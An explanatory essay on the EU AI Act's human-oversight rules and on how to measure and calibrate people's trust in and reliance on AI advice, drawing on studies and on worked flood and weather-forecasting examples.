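Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, override it and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

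Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act human oversight* argues that authority is most often missing, and that an overseer lacks it if her manager treats each override as an exception to investigate. These duties cover several of the conditions for useful review, but neither article explicitly requires that overseers have independent information or make different errors from the machine.

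The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure itself. One example is a system that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main. An AI system that disconnects part of a grid to protect the rest would probably count, but a general weather forecast probably wouldn't, even if a grid operator consults it every day. A storm warning can therefore fall outside Article 14 even if it affects far more lives than a pressure monitor.

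These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, including most medical devices, Sánchez gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies a grace period for existing systems, so some opaque systems already in use may remain exempt for longer.

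Even then, enforcement may be difficult. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the makers of AI systems and neglects the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. A maker can warn a water company's night operator about over-reliance in the manual, but it can't control whether she is alone on shift with forty other alarms to answer. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that she has to catch.

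## Measuring trust and matching it to reliability

A water company can check whether its night operator relies too much on an AI system by asking her how much she trusts it or by recording what she does with its advice. The two methods can give quite different results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

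### What people say

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires. The most common questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). People rate its 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the distrust ratings (a 6 becomes a 2) and average all 12.

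This average can be nearly the same for people with very different attitudes. Suppose one forecaster has no opinion of an AI hurricane model and gives every statement a 4, so her score is 4. Another relies on the model's tracks every day but is wary of its wind forecasts, and gives every statement a 6. His score is 4.3, although he knows where the model is strong and where it is weak.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched examples of trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted separate scales for trust and distrust acceptably well, but did not fit a single scale from distrust to trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes an earlier study of automation with a similar result. Anyone who uses the questionnaire should therefore report trust and distrust separately, which takes no extra questions.

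According to the expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), Jian and colleagues tested single words when they built the scale, but the final questionnaire consists of sentences, and they did not report how they turned the words into sentences. Later researchers often change the wording again, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and rarely check whether the new version still works.

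Scores on the scale vary with how well a system performs. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, had 270 people each read a short story about an AI product that had worked well or badly. For a medical diagnosis app, the average trust score was 4.7 after the good performance and 2.7 after the bad one. The researchers also produced a three-statement version, which is short enough to use several times in a shift.

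McGrath and colleagues asked people whether they would follow the app's recommendations, but nobody in the study used the app. Trust scores, together with the app's described performance and a few facts about each person, explained 73 to 88 per cent of the variation in the answers. Survey answers predict what people say they will do much better than they predict what people actually do.

A high trust score doesn't show that a system deserves trust. Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, asked 320 people to rate descriptions of AI systems that helped set prison sentences or plan meals. Ratings were higher when the description said that people could examine the model's reasoning, or that information about its training and testing would be available. The participants never saw the model or the information, so a vendor could raise a score like this by promising transparency, without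 changing the system.

Answers about trust are more useful when they include a number that can be checked. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a questionnaire in which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. If a forecaster says that a model predicts landfall to within 100 km in 95 per cent of storms, and past records show 70 per cent, her manager can tell that she overestimates the model's accuracy by 25 percentage points, but not whether she acts on that belief.

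### What people do

To measure how advice changes a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. The usual method is to ask for an answer, show the advice, and let the person revise the answer. When the answer is a number, the change gives the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a flood forecaster expects a river to peak at 3.0 m. The AI system predicts 4.0 m, and she settles on 3.4 m. She moved 0.4 m of the 1.0 m between her first estimate and the system's forecast, so her weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if she had ignored the system and 1 if she had adopted its forecast. The measure is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, because there is no gap to divide by.

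Whether 0.4 is a good weight depends on how accurate she and the system are. Let *σ* be her typical error, *τ* the system's typical error and *ρ* the correlation between the two. If neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that minimizes the average squared error is

(*σ*² − *ρστ*) / (*σ*² + *τ*² − 2*ρστ*).

If her typical error is 60 cm, the system's is 30 cm and the errors are independent, the best weight on the system's estimate is 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, because her own estimate then adds nothing to the system's. In both cases she moves too little toward the system's estimate.

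For yes-or-no decisions, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. Researchers also use the agreement fraction, which is how often the final answer matches the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found each measure in eight of them. Both measures are flawed because following wrong advice raises them just as much as following right advice.

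### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, fix this with two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person adopts the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps her own answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

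They leave out cases where the person and the AI gave the same first answer, because nobody can then tell whose judgement the person relied on.

Suppose a town's flood officer has to decide on each of 100 threatening days whether to issue a warning. She writes down her own decision, sees the AI system's, and then makes a final one:

| Who was right at first | Days | Days when the final decision was right |
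|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 58 |
| Only the officer | 12 | 4 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 18 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

Her relative AI reliance is 18/22, or 82 per cent, and her relative self-reliance is 4/12, or 33 per cent. The AI helps her a great deal, raising the number of days she is right from 70 to 80. But the AI alone would also have been right on 80 days, so the town gains nothing from having her review its advice. If she resisted the wrong advice on 8 of the 12 days instead of 4, she would be right on 84 days and the review would be worthwhile.

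Her final decision matches the AI's on 92 of the 100 days. If she resisted the AI's advice on 8 of the 12 days when it is wrong, the two would match on only 88 days, so agreement would fall as her decisions improved. A manager who judged the success of adoption by agreement would prefer the worse result.

An older measure also overstates how well she uses correct advice. The AI was right on 80 days, and her final answer was right on 76 of them, so she seems to follow correct advice 95 per cent of the time. But on 58 of those days she had already reached the same answer herself, so they don't show that she followed the advice.

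Estimating the two rates takes a lot of data, because each uses only some of the disagreements. With 4 successes in 12 cases, the officer's true rate of resisting wrong advice could plausibly be from about 10 to 65 per cent. Asking for a first answer may also change her behaviour, since designers use this method to reduce over-reliance. If she normally sees the AI's advice first, she could resist bad advice less often in practice than the measured rate suggests.

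### Following too often or on the wrong days

The officer accepts too much wrong advice, but the two rates don't show why. She may follow the AI too often, or she may follow it about as often as she should but on the wrong days. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these problems by comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case.

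Suppose the officer looks again at the 34 days when she and the AI disagreed at first, and finds that there was snow upstream on 10 of them:

| | Days of disagreement | AI was right | Officer followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No snow upstream | 24 | 20 (83%) | 18 (75%) |
| Snow upstream | 10 | 2 (20%) | 8 (80%) |

An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the 24 days without snow, getting 20 right, and the officer's first judgement on the 10 days with snow, getting 8 right. Adding the 58 days when both were right gives 58 + 20 + 8 = 86 correct decisions (*R*). The baseline is the 80 correct decisions made by the better of the AI alone and the officer alone, so combining them can add at most 6 (*Δ*).

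The officer followed the AI on 26 of the 34 days. If the ideal decision-maker had to follow it on 26 days too, she would choose the 24 without snow and any 2 of the others, and would be right on 84.8 days on average. Call this *M*, and call the officer's actual result of 80 *B*. Guo and colleagues then define two losses:

reliance loss = (*R* − *M*) / *Δ* = (86 − 84.8) / 6 = 20 per cent

discrimination loss = (*M* − *B*) / *Δ* = (84.8 − 80) / 6 = 80 per cent

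Telling the officer to trust the AI less would therefore help little. She needs to learn that the AI is unreliable when there is snow upstream. Her overall figures don't show this. She followed the AI in 76 per cent of disagreements and it was right in 65 per cent of them, so her trust seems to roughly match its reliability.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's team confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

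In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on it. An institution can compare *R* with the baseline before it spends money on training reviewers. If *R* is hardly higher, better judgement about when to follow the AI can't achieve much.

The method's main weakness is that the ideal decision-maker's score depends on how finely the analyst divides the cases. If the analyst treats each day as a separate category, she always picks the answer that turned out to be right, and *R* rises to 92. Guo and colleagues used this kind of upper limit in their main analysis, then checked that their conclusions held with coarser groups.

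### What changes reliance

Many researchers have tried to improve how people use AI advice, and a review by Raees and Papangelis found mixed results. Twenty of the 22 experiments they reviewed tested laypeople, often crowd workers on tasks outside their expertise, so the results are only an indirect guide to how a trained flood officer would behave.

People can lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model forecast, and make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

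Later results were less one-sided. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph and then showed them advice. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the researchers said it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they said it came from other people. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. But her team also found that professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithms less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

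Giving people some control over a model's forecasts seems to make them more willing to use it. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst's team found that about a third of participants chose an imperfect model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and about three-quarters did if they could adjust them slightly. Hurricane specialists can already adjust the forecasts their models produce.

Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable. Suppose an emergency manager is 90 per cent sure that a model misses 5 per cent of floods, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it misses 20 per cent. If it misses the next flood, her confidence in the lower miss rate should fall to 69 per cent (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.02) ≈ 0.69). A second miss in a row would lower it to 36 per cent. On these numbers, one miss is a reason to watch the model more closely, but not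 enough to conclude that it has the higher miss rate.

Displaying a system's confidence can help people decide when to follow it. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that people predicting strangers' incomes were better at judging when to trust a model if they could see its confidence, but their final predictions were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks, so that they can improve on its predictions when its confidence is low.

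Weather forecasts are a more encouraging example. In 2012 Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had people play a road maintenance manager deciding whether to pay for salting before a cold night. Those who saw the uncertainty in the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a single temperature. They also remained more willing to act on the forecasts when accuracy fell. This may be because a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of ice doesn't look wrong when no ice forms.

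Explanations often make people agree with the AI more, whether it is right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine, and showed about half of them which words had influenced the AI. That group adopted correct advice in 38.9 per cent of cases where they were wrong at first, compared with 29.6 per cent for the others. They resisted wrong advice slightly less often (69.5 per cent compared with 71.9), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

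The average trust score was 4.40 with explanations and 4.45 without, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour. The change may not have been an improvement, because the researchers had selected reviews on which the AI was right only half the time and did not tell participants how accurate it was.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people took more correct advice when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features mattered. But people who saw examples also resisted wrong advice less than those who saw no explanation. The drop was plausibly between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent.

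In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment from November, written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. They made no clear difference to how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. An explanation that simply makes people agree more is useful only where the AI is usually right when they disagree with it, as on the flood officer's days without snow.

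Prompts that make people think before they see or accept advice have the opposite weakness. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that they can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Suppose such a prompt led the flood officer to resist wrong advice on 7 of the 12 days, up from 4, but to adopt right advice on only 14 of the 22, down from 18. She would be right on 79 days instead of 80.

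Without feedback on outcomes, people look for other signs of quality. In 2021 Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin found that people who had no information about a model's performance relied on it more if it agreed with them when they felt sure of their own answer. Figures on the model's overall performance changed how much this agreement affected their reliance. Agreement is a risky test, because a model that makes the same mistakes as its user will pass it. Raees and Papangelis add that few experiments track how reliance changes over time, so it isn't known how quickly feedback corrects it.

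Fluent answers from language models can also inspire too much confidence. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 that people who read the models' explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that answers beginning with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with a system less and answer medical questions more accurately.

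For the experiment in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain in fewer than 50 words why a hotel review was genuine, or why it was deceptive, depending on the verdict they wanted explained. ChatGPT could have written an explanation for the opposite verdict just as quickly, so a convincing explanation doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

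### How weather forecasters judge AI guidance

Weather forecasters differ from most participants in these experiments because they know the subject, use the same tools for years and see the results. In a 2024 study, Mariana Cains and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service about new AI guidance on either severe hail or storm structure. They asked how the guidance's training, inputs, performance and developers affected the forecasters' view of it, and concluded that forecasters come to see guidance as trustworthy over time rather than when they are first shown it.

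That is sensible, since a first demonstration is little evidence of reliability. But the study recorded what forecasters said in interviews and did not measure whether they used the guidance more when it was right. McGovern and colleagues, whose institute works with forecasters and emergency managers, similarly say that trust depends partly on experience with a model and its documented performance across extreme events. They don't report measuring reliance either.

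Some evidence about behaviour comes from the Hazardous Weather Testbed, where the US weather agency NOAA lets forecasters and emergency managers try new tools during severe weather. In 2018 Christopher Karstens and colleagues described four years of trials in which forecasters could use automated first guesses of a storm's danger. Forecasters used them more each year, which the researchers linked to improvements in the software, the guidance and the working methods. Of these, only better guidance would justify more reliance. If forecasters used the first guesses more because the screens were easier to read, they might have done so even if the guidance was getting worse.

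In Texas, people outside the weather service use AI guidance to help rescue sea turtles. When shallow coastal water gets too cold, the turtles become too lethargic to swim, and most die unless volunteers collect them. A neural network has predicted these events since the late 2000s, and barge operators voluntarily stop sailing through the area when agencies ask them to. McGovern and colleagues report that the first stoppage, in January 2010, came with 48 hours' notice, and that notice has since increased to as much as 120 hours.

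A company that stops shipping for days because of a forecast is clearly relying on it. Judging whether that reliance is appropriate would require comparing the stoppages with the water temperatures that followed, and counting the cold spells when the barges kept moving. McGovern and colleagues say the programme offers a chance to study how trust in its model developed.

The hurricane centre can't calculate Schemmer's two rates from its published record, because its forecasters see DeepMind's track before they settle on their own. It could sometimes ask a few of them to draw a track before seeing DeepMind's, though they may not have time during a storm. No published study appears to have measured how often emergency managers follow AI guidance when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong.

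### Bringing reliance into line

An institution can measure this for its own staff with past cases, as long as they don't know or remember the outcomes:

1. Staff decide each case, see the AI's advice and decide again.
2. Someone sorts the disagreements into types chosen in advance, such as days with and without snow upstream.
3. For each type, they compare how often the AI was right with how often staff followed it.
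4. They change one thing where the mismatch does most harm.
5. They measure again, on new cases.

The two percentages in the third step need not be equal, and making them equal can lower accuracy. The AI was right on 83 per cent of the flood officer's disagreements without snow. If she followed it on a random 83 per cent of them, she would be right only 72 per cent of the time (0.83 × 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.17). Unless she has another way to tell the good advice from the bad, she should follow it every time and be right on 83 per cent. If missed floods do far more harm than false alarms, the comparison should weight errors by the harm they do instead of counting them equally.

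The officer first needs to know how reliable the AI is in snow. The town could add a notice to the AI's advice on snowy days, saying that it was right in only 2 of 10 past disagreements. The notice should appear in only a random half of new snowy cases, so that the town can separate its effect from any improvement the officer makes through practice. If the notice cuts the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI from 80 to 40 per cent, the town will need about 25 snowy disagreements with the notice and 25 without it to have a good chance of detecting the drop.

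The town should also check the days without snow, because a warning about one weakness can make people distrust the AI in general. Suppose that over 34 days like the original ones, the officer now follows the AI on 4 of the 10 snowy days instead of 8, and on 12 of the 24 others instead of 18. If she chooses at random which days of each type to follow it, she gains about 2.4 correct decisions on the snowy days and loses 4 on the rest. The notice has then made her decisions worse overall, even though it improved them on snowy days as intended.

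If a notice fails, the town can try something else, such as displaying a probability or prompting the user to record her own decision first. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, so that they encourage her to take good advice without adding to over-reliance at other times. Changing several things at once may get a quicker result, but the town won't know which changes to keep.

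An institution can also use past cases to test directly whether trust is warranted. It can secretly give some staff advice from a weakened version of the AI, let them see the outcomes as they go, and record whether they start to follow the advice less. If they don't, they might not notice a real decline in the AI's performance either. The institution should run this test only in exercises and tell staff about it afterwards.

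The sea wall engineer can't do any of this for a projection of the 2080s, but she can write down her design before and after she sees the AI's advice. If she had planned a wall of 4.0 m, the AI recommended 5.0 m and she chose 4.8 m, her weight of advice was 0.8. Whoever reviews the wall in 20 years will know that 80 cm of its height came from the model, and can reconsider that part if the model has lost credibility.
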